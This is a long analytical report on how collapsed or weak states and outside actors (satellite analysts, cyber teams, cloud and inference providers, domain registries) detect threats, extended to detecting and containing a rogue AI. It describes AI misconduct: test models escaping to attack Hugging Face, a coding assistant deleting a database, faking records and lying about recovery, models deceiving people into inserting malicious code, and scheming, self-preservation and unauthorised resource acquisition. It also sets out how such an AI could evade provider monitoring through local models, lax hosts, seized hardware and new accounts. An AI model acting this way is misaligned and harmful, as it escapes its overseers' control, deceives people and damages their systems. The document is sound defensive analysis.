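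The RSF captured El-Fasher on 26 October 2025. The next day, the Yale lab published a report with images taken that day, according to Sudan Tribune's *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025). The images showed objects consistent with human bodies and reddish ground that had not been visible before. Detection took about a day, even though the city had almost no working communications.

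The lab was less accurate about timing. It judged an assault imminent in November 2023, but the siege began the following spring and the city held out for another year and a half. The forecast was still useful because it identified the place, the attackers and the likely victims. But a warning repeated for almost two years can lose its urgency, as may have happened in Beirut.

### How the ground evidence compared

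In December 2025 the lab reported at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains, according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025). The New Arab's *RSF destroying evidence of atrocities in Sudan* reports that nearly 60 of them disappeared within a month and that eight patches of disturbed earth appeared near the sites of killings. If analysts had obtained their first images a month later, they could have missed about 40 percent of the clusters.

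UN human rights staff interviewed more than 140 victims and witnesses in Sudan and eastern Chad. They documented over 6,000 killings in the first three days, at least 4,400 in El-Fasher and more than 1,600 on the roads out, according to JusticeInfo's *War crimes committed in Sudan's El-Fasher*. In one incident, fighters fired heavy weapons at 1,000 people sheltering at a university dormitory and killed around 500, UN News (2026) reports. The satellite images matched videos the fighters had posted, according to Arab News' *New satellite images suggest ‘mass graves’ in Sudan’s El-Fasher*.

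The sources agree that mass killing took place but differ on its scale. Raymond says that as many as 60,000 people may have been murdered in October and November. The UN figure covers only three days, and the UN considers the full toll of the offensive much higher, so the two numbers do not contradict each other. But images are much better for confirming a massacre than for counting its victims, and 60,000 deaths would mean an average of 400 bodies for each of the 150 clusters. The estimate must therefore depend heavily on the lab's other evidence, which included reports from people on the ground, UN figures and Sudanese journalism.

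Interviews also provided evidence of intent, which images could not show. In February 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the RSF had meant to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities of El Fasher in whole or in part. It based this conclusion partly on evidence of rape and torture and on the perpetrators' own statements, according to Global Issues' *Sudan* (2026).

### Why the warnings did not stop the killing

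Governments had enough information to expect the killings. Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026) calls the atrocities "wholly predictable". Sudan's army and its allies had the authority to defend El Fasher but lost the battle. The Security Council could have authorised a force but did not. The RSF could have stopped at any time, but its fighters were filming their own crimes, so a report of those crimes was unlikely to persuade it to stop.

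The United States sanctioned three RSF commanders on 19 February 2026, nearly four months after the city fell, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Specter of Genocide Returns to Darfur*. Britain and the European Union had already imposed similar sanctions.

Raymond considers the massacre preventable, but a peacekeeping brigade might have arrived too late or been too weak to hold off the RSF. Raymond had also proposed the deployment and so is not a neutral judge of it. Even so, better satellite images would hardly have changed the outcome, because the lab had already told the governments concerned what it expected.

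### Foreign investigators in Albania's networks

Albania's government, a NATO member's and far from collapse, also failed to notice a serious threat. In May 2021 hackers probably entered a government network through a document-sharing server with an unpatched flaw known since 2019. They created an account that looked like one of the mail system's automatic maintenance accounts and copied emails for months. On 15 July 2022 Iranian state-sponsored hackers began encrypting and erasing files.

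Albania then called in Microsoft's response team (Microsoft, 2022). FBI and CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022) dates the first intrusion to about 14 months before the attack. That is more than twice the 195 days that hackers are known to have spent inside Ukraine's Kyivstar. The foreign investigators could reconstruct the intrusion only after the attackers had revealed themselves.

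Microsoft had evidence from other countries that an Albanian analyst would probably have lacked. The program that erased the disks used the same licence key as one from a 2019 attack on a Middle Eastern energy company. The encryption program had a digital certificate that Microsoft had seen on only 15 other files, several of them linked to Iran. These matches helped Microsoft attribute the attack to the Iranian government.

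Albania publicly blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations, but a second wave of attacks followed in September. It hit a system that checks passports and searches lists of fugitives, according to The Record's *Iran-linked incidents spurred Cyber Command to send 'hunt forward' team to Albania* (2023). The attackers had therefore damaged one of the state's own means of detecting threats. The US military sent about two dozen specialists only after this second attack, and they stayed for three months.

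According to U.S. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023), such teams search only the networks that the host government has chosen and opened to them, and they leave local staff to remove any threats. With the host's permission, they also take what they learn back to the United States. This gives the United States a reason to help, but a government that distrusts it may see the visit as a chance for the team to spy. In a country with rival governments, the team would first have to decide whose invitation counts.

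Albania's own cyber authority counted 14.6 million attempted attacks in the first half of 2026, according to *Albania Records More Than 14.6 Million Cyberattack Attempts* (Albanian Daily News, 2026). The authority did not disclose whether any had succeeded, so the count does not show whether Albania would now detect an intruder sooner.

### How often victims learn of intrusions from outsiders

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks its consultants investigated in 2025.

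| How the victim first learned of the intrusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems found evidence | 43% | 52% |
| An outside organisation told it | 43% | 34% |
| The attackers told it | about 14% | 14% |

Nearly half the victims in 2025 learned of the intrusion from somebody else, though in 14 percent of cases this was the attacker, often with a ransom demand. The share of intrusions that outside organisations reported fell by nine percentage points in a year, but this may be because victims became better at finding intruders themselves, rather than because those organisations sent fewer warnings.

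Outside warnings tend to come later than victims' own discoveries. Intruders had been inside for a median of 25 days when an outsider raised the alarm, compared with nine days when the victim found the intrusion, according to a longform.social summary of the report. The median was 14 days across all cases but 122 days for spying.

Outsiders often find a victim by watching the attacker. Police may seize a server that holds stolen files, or a security company may see a network contacting a known malicious address. These methods probably work better against known groups than against a new attacker whose servers nobody is watching.

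Mandiant's clients are also organisations that learned of an intrusion and could hire an investigator, so a ministry in Sudan or Yemen is much less likely to appear in its data. Weak states probably depend more than others on outside warnings, but nobody seems to have measured how much more, or how many of the warnings go unread.

### Money, permission and access in 2026

Outside observers depend on governments too. The Yale lab stopped accepting State Department money in January 2024 so that it could warn independently about El Fasher, and private donors took over. Other programmes had their funding cut. The USAID-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network went offline for several months in early 2025. The State Department also ended its support for the Yale lab's work tracing Ukrainian children taken to Russia.

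Governments can restrict access to satellite images even when private companies own the satellites. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images on an American government platform. Buying images from companies in several countries reduces this risk. Middle East Eye (2025) illustrated its coverage of El Fasher with an image from Vantor, an American company, while JURIST used one from Europe's Airbus.

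On the ground, both sides in Sudan have obstructed observers. The New Arab reports that communications in El Fasher remained cut after the RSF took over, and that the UN and aid groups repeatedly demanded safe access. Two days after the city fell, the army-backed government ordered two senior World Food Programme officials to leave the country. Observers can still use satellite images without permission to enter Sudan, but the images cannot replace interviews with people whom aid workers can no longer reach.

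The Yale lab was still working in late 2026. In August it warned of a major military build-up at an Ethiopian base near the border, according to Radio Dabanga's *Yale researchers warn of major military build-up at Ethiopian base* (2026). In November it confirmed that the army had bombarded residential areas of El Nahud, in West Kordofan. This time it withheld the exact locations and images of damage to protect the many civilians who remained there, as allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026) reports. The precaution is sensible because armed groups can read public reports too, but it makes the findings harder for others to check.

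American cyber teams also carried out more than two dozen missions on foreign networks in 2025, according to the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026). In recent years, they have deployed more than a hundred times to over 30 countries.

### What outsiders cannot replace

Outsiders can often take over the first two steps of the detection chain, recording and recognising threats, but they seldom have the authority to decide and act inside the country. To illustrate, suppose a collapsed state has a 30 percent chance of success at each of the first two steps, 50 percent at reporting, and 40 percent each at deciding and acting. It stops 0.7 percent of threats. If outsiders raise the chances of recording and recognising to 90 percent each, it stops 6.5 percent, about nine times as many. Even if outsiders recorded, recognised and reported every threat, the state would stop at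 most 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4).

Outsiders can sometimes act without the state, usually because they already control something relevant to the threat. A medical charity can isolate patients in its own clinic, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze a suspect's tokens. The UN Security Council can authorise force without a government's consent, but its members have to agree, and some may support one side in the conflict. In most other cases, somebody inside the country still has to close a road, disconnect a server or let doctors in.

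## Cloud, chip and network providers as detectors of a rogue AI

Outsiders might be able to stop a rogue AI without the host state's help, because a few large companies own most of the computers that can run the strongest models. If so, it hardly matters that Sudan has lost its data centres or that Yemen has two governments. An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Its files might be on a server in Aden while the model runs on chips in Virginia or Frankfurt. The company that owns those chips handles the traffic, bills the account and can close it.

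This argument is strong for the largest models but gets weaker as smaller models improve, and it has little bearing on what happens to the server in Aden.

### Where the chips are

Oxford University researchers found 132 hubs in 33 countries where customers can rent AI chips from a public cloud company, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26, China had 22 and the European Union had 27. South Africa was the only African country with a hub, so Sudan and Libya had none. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to inference, which means running a finished model rather than training a new one. Those chips would be enough to run a rogue AI that already had its model.

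The researchers call places with no AI chips for rent "compute deserts", TIME reports. A lack of chips doesn't by itself indicate a weak state, since the OECD found that some of its members also hosted no public cloud AI computing.

Ownership of AI computing capacity is more concentrated than its location. US and Chinese companies run more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to the NZ Herald. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

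Companies also tend to build AI data centres in countries with functioning governments. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region account for over 90 percent of the leading firms' projected AI capacity, and lists stable policy among the attractions. A provider in those regions can usually call on police and courts.

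But a rogue AI would not need a large share of the world's chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If five companies own 71 percent of that, others own about 5 million. Most of those are probably in well-run data centres too, but a thousandth of them would be 5,000 chips, enough to run about 300 copies of a model that needs 16 chips.

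Governments do not know where all the chips are, either. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips.

### What an inference provider can see

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect an AI operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security and open-source investigation, and listed 12 traces that such a system might leave. They concluded that the most reliable point of detection available was traffic to inference providers, which run AI models on their own computers and sell access to them.

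They base their reasoning on the size of the strongest models. A cybersecurity director told them that running one takes at least 8 to 16 AI chips, and 72 or more for some designs. An agent on an ordinary computer therefore has to send each step of its work to a provider and wait for the answer, though it could disguise what it was doing. The provider can link every request to an account and a bill. Network operators along the way can see the connection, but encryption normally hides its content.

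There is little evidence for ranking this trace first. Only four of the interviews informed the study's chapter on infrastructure, and it was the cybersecurity director who called this the "single most reliable" strategy. The study's summary rates the trace high in value but only medium in feasibility. It gives high ratings for both to transcripts in which users report an AI misbehaving, and to work far more thorough than the task required.

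The main practical difficulty is telling a rogue AI apart from innocent customers. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce five million tokens, or fragments of words, in a day, at a cost of about $75. Many small software companies spend that much. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, one of which is used by a rogue AI, and an alarm that always catches that account but also flags 0.1 percent of the others. Staff would have to rule out about 1,000 innocent customers.

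An AI security engineer told the researchers that attempts to flag abnormal computer behaviour automatically had never really succeeded, and that lists of known threat patterns worked better. This is discouraging for anyone trying to detect new threats. A rogue AI might also have learned what its monitors look for. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that developers train models on texts that describe how defenders detect malicious behaviour.

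The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight. Most were failures in ordinary use, and Bollinger and colleagues caution that they are not evidence of AI systems operating by themselves in the wild. The method also depends on users noticing something odd and posting it.

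Providers would find it especially hard to detect a misaligned AI that a customer had installed deliberately. Bollinger and colleagues describe a defence ministry that installs an AI to manage its supplies, and the system gradually makes decisions that commanders never intended. Every connection is authorised and the ministry pays the bill, so the activity looks normal to the provider.

### What disappears when models run locally

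How much anyone can observe depends on where the agent and its model run. Bollinger and colleagues compare four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the detailed records | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in an organisation's own cloud system | The organisation and the model provider | Almost nothing unless files leak |
| Agent built into a software company's product | The software company | The company's general standard of security |
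| Agent on a private computer, model at a provider | The computer's owner and the provider | Connections to the provider |
| Agent and model both on a private computer | The computer's owner | Close to nothing |

The last arrangement requires an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. No provider handles the requests or sends a bill. Supporters of monitoring reply that such models are too weak to matter. A software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that models running on computers costing under $5,000 have "extremely limited" reasoning.

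That reply is becoming less convincing. The memory a model needs is roughly

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. This fits the cybersecurity director's estimate. A model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, needs about 16 gigabytes plus some working memory, which a good gaming computer can supply.

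Stanford HAI reports that an open model of that size, OLMo 3.1 Think, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Doing well on benchmarks is much easier than evading detection for months. But Generous and colleagues also judged in 2025 that open models were not far behind the industry's best.

Provider monitoring may therefore work for only a limited time after each advance. If an ability reaches home computers two years after it first appears in the largest models, any AI with that ability has to run in a data centre for those two years, but may not have to afterwards. Expensive hardware could lengthen this period. One interviewee said that the price of computer memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, which would push more users towards cloud companies.

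Instead of using a large provider or a home computer, a rogue AI could rent chips from a small hosting company that asks few questions. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories, so the owner of the chips, rather than the developer of a famous model, would often have to notice the rogue AI.

A rogue AI could also use equipment seized in a war. When the Rapid Support Forces took over the tower that housed Sudan's government data centre, the centre's owners could no longer supervise the machines inside. There is no evidence that those machines could run a leading model, but ordinary servers can store an agent's files and send its requests. An armed group that captured better hardware might use it for its own purposes without knowing that a rogue AI was also on it.

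### Who noticed the July 2026 intrusion

An incident in July 2026 suggests how quickly an AI company notices its own models misbehaving. Models that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI could still switch the models off, so this was not a loss of control in the strict sense.

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the discovery to earlier that week, four to seven days after the attack began. Hugging Face informed law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape only over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI announced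 on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI, which ran the models, took nine or ten days to find out, and by then the victim had gone public. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had also missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full capabilities. It argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company could have detected the attack but had not applied its monitoring where it was needed. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a developer's internal tests are one of the more likely places for a rogue AI to start.

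OpenAI's records were useful once the company knew what to look for. Forlini reports that OpenAI traced the models' activity to four accounts at four public services and said it would notify the owners, some of whom may not have noticed anything.

However, the first public alarm came from a victim with skilled staff and good monitoring. A hospital in Khartoum probably would not have raised one, and OpenAI might then have taken longer to investigate.

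### How domain registries contained the Conficker worm

Private companies have tried before to contain harmful software that no single government could stop. Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008 onwards. Each infected computer generated a daily list of website names and tried to contact them for instructions, so the worm's author could take command by registering one of the names. But researchers worked out how the worm generated its list, so they could register or block the names first.

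Early versions of the Conficker worm used 250 domain names a day under no more than eight endings, such as .com and .org. In February 2009 Microsoft, security companies, ICANN and several registries, the organisations that manage the names under each ending, formed what became the Conficker Working Group. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how the worm's author responded within weeks with a new version that would, from 1 April, draw on 50,000 names a day under 110 endings, most of them national.

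The group had less than three weeks to organise registries in more than 100 countries, according to *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review by The Rendon Group that the US government funded. Most national registries had no formal relationship with ICANN and answered to local law, as SecurityWeek explains, so ICANN could only ask for their help. Some of its contact details were wrong or led to people with no authority to act. Some registries refused to block names without a court order, even though the list of names changed every day, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

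Stronger states were also poorly prepared. Ritchie (2009), who worked for Canada's registry, told an ICANN meeting that the registries had lacked blocking mechanisms, policies and available resources. China's registry, by contrast, agreed quickly and blocked every affected name.

A single uncooperative registry could have undone much of this work. Each infected computer tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so one unblocked name would have reached 1 percent of them. Nearly a million computers had the new version, which makes about 10,000 computers a day. If the author had found one open name every day for 30 days, the share reached would have been

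1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Zeigast, in *Conficker Sinkhole*, a set of slides by one of the responders, accordingly treats anything short of complete success as failure.

The vast majority of registries eventually cooperated. The Rendon Group reports that they blocked every name on 1 April and that nothing happened. Some computers had picked up the new version in March through two names that the working group had mistakenly left unblocked. The weakest registries took up a lot of the volunteers' time, but there is no evidence that any of them let the author through.

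The new version also let infected computers pass files directly to each other without using the domain names, and the author spread another update that way on 8 April. Blocking the names also did not clean infected computers. About seven million were still infected that October, which the group considered its biggest failure. Many owners had never installed Microsoft's fix, and millions of computers with counterfeit copies of Windows could not get it.

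If a rogue AI relied on inference providers, defenders would need help from far fewer organizations than the 110 domain registries they had to work with against Conficker, which should make cooperation easier. The AI could avoid these providers by running open-weight models, much as Conficker got around the registries by sharing files directly between infected computers. To block names under Yemen's .ye domain today, defenders would have to ask the Houthis, who control it.

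### What the law requires of providers

Providers often know less about their customers than banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Yet Bollinger and colleagues found in June 2026 that people could still access commercial models under a pseudonym. False records like those in Libya's civil registry could get a customer through even a strict check.

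Developers have heavier duties to report incidents than chip owners do. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Cloud companies in the EU must send a first warning of a significant cybersecurity incident within 24 hours. But a customer, human or AI, who pays on time and disrupts nothing does not cause an incident that the cloud company would have to report under this rule.

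These deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of something, so they would not have shortened the nine or ten days that OpenAI took in July. The reports also go to authorities in Europe or California, so none of these rules would ensure that a ministry in Khartoum heard about a rogue agent on a server in its city.

Some providers let business customers switch off all logging of their requests. Customers can have good reasons to do so, such as protecting patients' records, but it removes much of the evidence an investigator would want. Bollinger and colleagues propose formal arrangements for sharing data with independent monitors. One of their interviewees thought companies were "deeply unlikely" to share data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

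### Shutdowns that need a working state

Providers can switch off their own machines, but larger shutdowns require governments. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes:

| Class | What someone shuts down | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Often the developer or owner alone |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, cloud regions or parts of the network | Governments, often several together |
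| 2 | Critical infrastructure such as power and production | Governments, at the highest political level |

Class 2 measures could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for the most extreme threats. The case for ignoring host states is strongest in Class 0, if the AI is running on a provider's own equipment. According to Gruetzemacher, for a short period after an escape, an AI still depends on computers that others can identify and has not yet made spare copies. A provider that acts within that period might end the incident without asking any government.

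Class 1 measures assume that the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach and control. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this may be false if the AI has spread to consumer devices. It may also be false where a government does not control its country's infrastructure, as with Yemen's main network. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to involve just two or three data centres, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread to many. The need for government help could therefore arise suddenly.

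Closing an account may achieve little if the agent survives elsewhere. Suppose a provider takes D days to detect and close each account, and the agent on the server in Aden needs R days to open another. The agent then has access to a model for this share of the time:

D / (D + R)

If detection takes 10 days (D) and finding a new account takes one day (R), the share is 91 percent. Cutting detection to one day reduces the share to 50 percent. If providers also warn each other about closed accounts, so that finding a new one takes 10 days, the share falls to 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that sharing warnings helps about as much as faster detection. Stablecoin issuers could also help by freezing the money that pays for new accounts.

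Even then, the server, the agent's files and anyone helping the agent would remain. In Germany, a company could ask the police to enter the building, seize the server and arrest the helper. In Aden, the company might first have to find out which armed group controls the street. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing dedicated teams and placing resources in advance in case a malicious AI escapes human control. A foreign team would still need permission from whoever held the building, or enough force to enter without it.

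## What a degraded state could notice or stop if a misaligned AI operated there

War and disaster matter in theories of AI catastrophe because they can leave a society unable to recover. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that training could produce AI systems that seek influence, since performing well in training is a good way to gain it. Such systems would mostly do useful work as long as people could shut down any that misbehaved. Their incentives would change once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Christiano expects this to happen during a war, natural disaster, serious cyberattack or other period of heightened vulnerability. The crisis could also trigger the failures by exposing automated systems to conditions unlike those in their training.

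In a comment on the essay, Richard Ngo argued that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police each other. He added that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that leaders have no way to coordinate one. Wei Dai replied that in China's warlord era, many military commanders became warlords without much coordination. Ngo later reread the essay, found that it did not distinguish recoverable shocks from irrecoverable ones, and became less confident in the scenario. Christiano lists war among the factors that would make the danger worse, and regards unity and stability as a stopgap.

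The essay is about societies that depend heavily on automation, so it applies more directly to a war in the countries that host most AI chips than to the collapse of Sudan, which would matter mainly if an AI used the country as a refuge. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky explains that AI systems might want a refuge because they would need property where nobody could shut them down. Human allies could rent servers and acquire buildings for them, and the authorities could find it very hard to recognise the danger because the property would officially belong to a human. Strong states would face this difficulty too, since a land registry lists a building's owner, not what happens inside it. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, tentatively objects that the story leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of real events.

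### The case that collapsed states hardly matter

A collapsed state has little that an AI would need, because chips, money and reliable power are mostly in rich countries. An AI that depended on Sudan's mobile networks would have lost its connection in February 2024, when an outage cut off millions of people. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, the computer scientist John Thickstun says it is "completely unrealistic" that the best current models could keep reappearing around the world, because they need massive data centres.

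The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. If hardly any AI would operate in Sudan, the threat there is close to zero, so the country's extreme vulnerability adds little risk. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows a similar idea from criminology, which explains harmful conduct as the result of motivation, capability and weak control acting together. State collapse weakens control but doesn't give an AI a motive or new abilities.

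An AI could go unnoticed even in a state that has not failed. OpenAI took nine or ten days to discover that its own models had attacked another company, and intruders were in Kyivstar's systems for more than half a year. Karnofsky's scenario also includes AI systems that operate from a company's own servers while appearing to do their jobs.

These are good reasons to doubt that an AI would move its main operation to a country like Sudan, but they do not rule out a smaller presence, such as a server that stores files or a person who collects cash. Thickstun's argument is also weaker for a single copy of a model than for a worldwide takeover, since one copy may need only 8 to 16 chips.

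### What an AI would need and who would see it

Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed case of a rogue AI to test their methods on, so the following account of what the country could notice or stop if one operated there is inferred from how each office handled other threats.

| Need | Trace | Who would normally see it | Lebanon in 2021 | Sudan in 2024 | Who abroad might see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
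| Computing | Imported hardware, steady power use, requests to a model provider | Customs, power company | Most offices open one day a week | Little control over the western borders | Inference providers, internet scanners |
| Money | Transfers and currency exchange | Banks, financial intelligence unit | Unit working, but much trade in cash | Many payments outside official oversight | Crypto exchanges, stablecoin issuers, correspondent banks |
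| Human helpers | Messages, wages, gossip | Police, intelligence service | Able to investigate a tip | Two armed authorities, each with its own territory | AI companies, recruitment websites |
| Premises | Leases, deliveries, generators | Land registry, local council, neighbours | Registry vulnerable to bribery | Depends on who holds the street | Satellite analysts, but only outdoors |
| Connections | Network traffic, phone or satellite contracts | Telecom companies, national CERT | Networks working, few specialists | No regular coverage in much of the west | Network monitors, satellite internet companies |

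Collapse can make some traces of a misaligned AI easier to notice. An AI running on 16 chips would draw 16 kilowatts day and night, assuming one kilowatt per chip, including cooling. A power company in a rich city would not find that unusual, since a small factory might use as much. In Beirut in 2021, where the mains kept failing and petrol was scarce, the building would have needed a generator and regular fuel deliveries. The neighbours would probably have noticed, but they would have suspected someone of hoarding fuel or mining cryptocurrency. Anyone who wanted to report it would also have had to find a government office that was open.

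Investigators could notice a misaligned AI's money when someone spends it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that for an AI, acquiring cryptocurrency is virtually the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easy to swap for goods and services. In a cash economy, the money changers and landlords who make the swap could tell investigators a lot, but they seldom file reports.

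People whom an AI approaches could also report it. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick people into inserting malicious code into a public software project. A programmer who receives such a request can report it to the project or the AI company. A courier in Nyala who is suspicious of an employer has fewer options, and the local armed group may be the only authority in town.

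### Running the detection chain

The five-step formula shows how these weaknesses combine. The numbers below are invented. In this example, every state has a low chance of recognising the AI because no authority has a known signature to look for, and Lebanon has a fairly high chance of acting because its army kept working.

| Step | Intact state | State like Lebanon in 2021 | State like Sudan in 2024 |
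|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Recognise | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Report | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Decide | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Act | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of stopping the local operation | 12% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

The ranking proves nothing, because it follows from the numbers chosen for each step. Changing the assumptions is more informative.

| Changed assumption | Intact | Like Lebanon | Like Sudan |
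|---|---|---|---|
| The operation resembles a familiar crime, so the chance of recognition is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 | 32% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Each of the AI's five needs gives a separate, independent chance of noticing it | 41% | 2% | 0.1% |
| A foreign company identifies the AI and convinces the right official | 63% | 18% | 9% |
| The same, and the force that holds the area in the Sudan-like state acts readily (decide 0.7, act 0.8) | 63% | 18% | 56% |

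A convincing warning from abroad helps both weak states far more than better recognition or extra traces. It replaces the first three steps, including recognition, the step both states do worst, so success then depends only on deciding and acting. But the warning has to reach someone who controls the building, and in Sudan that person might be an officer of a force under foreign sanctions.

The comparison between Lebanon and Sudan no longer holds after these changes. With a warning and a willing commander, the Sudan-like state does three times as well as the Lebanon-like one and nearly as well as the intact state. The commander can send soldiers to a building the same afternoon without waiting for a judge's signature, though this speed is useful only if the warning is right.

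The first table also supports the view that collapsed states hardly matter, at least for now. The intact state misses 88 percent of such operations and the Sudan-like state misses nearly all of them, so an AI would be only about 1.14 times as likely to escape in the collapsed state. If AI systems were even 20 percent more likely to operate in the intact state, more of them would escape there. But weak states become more important as strong states get better at detection. If the intact state improved enough to stop 90 percent of these operations, an AI would be ten times as likely to escape in the collapsed state.

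### Warning signs, and an AI that a ministry installs itself

If a ministry or aid agency had installed a misaligned AI, the AI would not need to hire couriers or rent a cellar. Bollinger and colleagues call this institutional compromise and give the example of a defence ministry's supply system. They consider it the more immediate danger because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have.

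The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven warning signs for loss of control over AI. The table's last column is an inference about who would be best placed to see each one.

| Warning sign | Meaning | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to comply | Developer or operator, from records and tests |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | The people targeted, if they realise it |
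| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Anyone with independent records |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Operator |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or human help beyond its permissions | Operator, sellers, recruits |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that worked in training but does harm elsewhere | The people harmed |
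| Drift | Gradually losing alignment during use | Anyone who compares old results with new ones |

The institute argues that deceptive AI could go undetected for long periods in countries with conflict or weak oversight. It gives no measurements, but its example of an AI that distributes humanitarian aid shows how this could happen. The AI might learn to maximise speed and neglect people who are hard to reach. Suppose deliveries take two days to each of 80 villages near a road and ten days to each of 20 remote ones, an average of 3.6 days. If the AI drops the remote villages, the average for completed deliveries falls 44 percent to two days. The programme then appears to have improved, and people in the remote villages can't call to report the missing aid because phones don't work there.

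Such a system would be misaligned but not necessarily rogue, since the agency could still switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. An office that has lost most of its staff seems especially prone to this, because it may have nobody left who can do the work without the AI.

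Paper records could help a degraded state notice if a misaligned AI had tampered with its data. The institute describes a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the original. In many Lebanese government offices, the only backups were paper files. Paper is a poor way to run a ministry, but software cannot alter it, so a clerk could check the database against the files for missing or false entries.

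The institute also grades the overall danger from Level 0, where no warning signs have been observed, to Level 5, where control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. A country that applied the scale to itself without monitoring its AI systems would report Level 0, much as Darfur's clinics reported no unusual events.

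### Stopping an AI without recognising it

A state could end an AI's local operation by accident, without understanding what it was stopping. Soldiers could seize the building because its owner has not paid for fuel, or a telecom company could disconnect the customer for sending suspicious traffic. In February 2024, RSF fighters forced Sudan's three main mobile networks offline, which required no knowledge of computing.

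But this kind of success may not last. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If the state lifts containment without neutralising the AI, the threat returns. A platoon can contain an AI by unplugging a server, but finding out whether other copies exist takes specialists and intact records. Soldiers who loot or smash the server may destroy the evidence. Ukraine's railway had experts who searched its backups for malicious code before relying on them again, but many damaged states have lost such people.

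Blunt measures can also do more harm than the danger they address. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, s the chance that a measure works, H the harm it would prevent and C its cost. The measure is worth taking if

q × s × H > C

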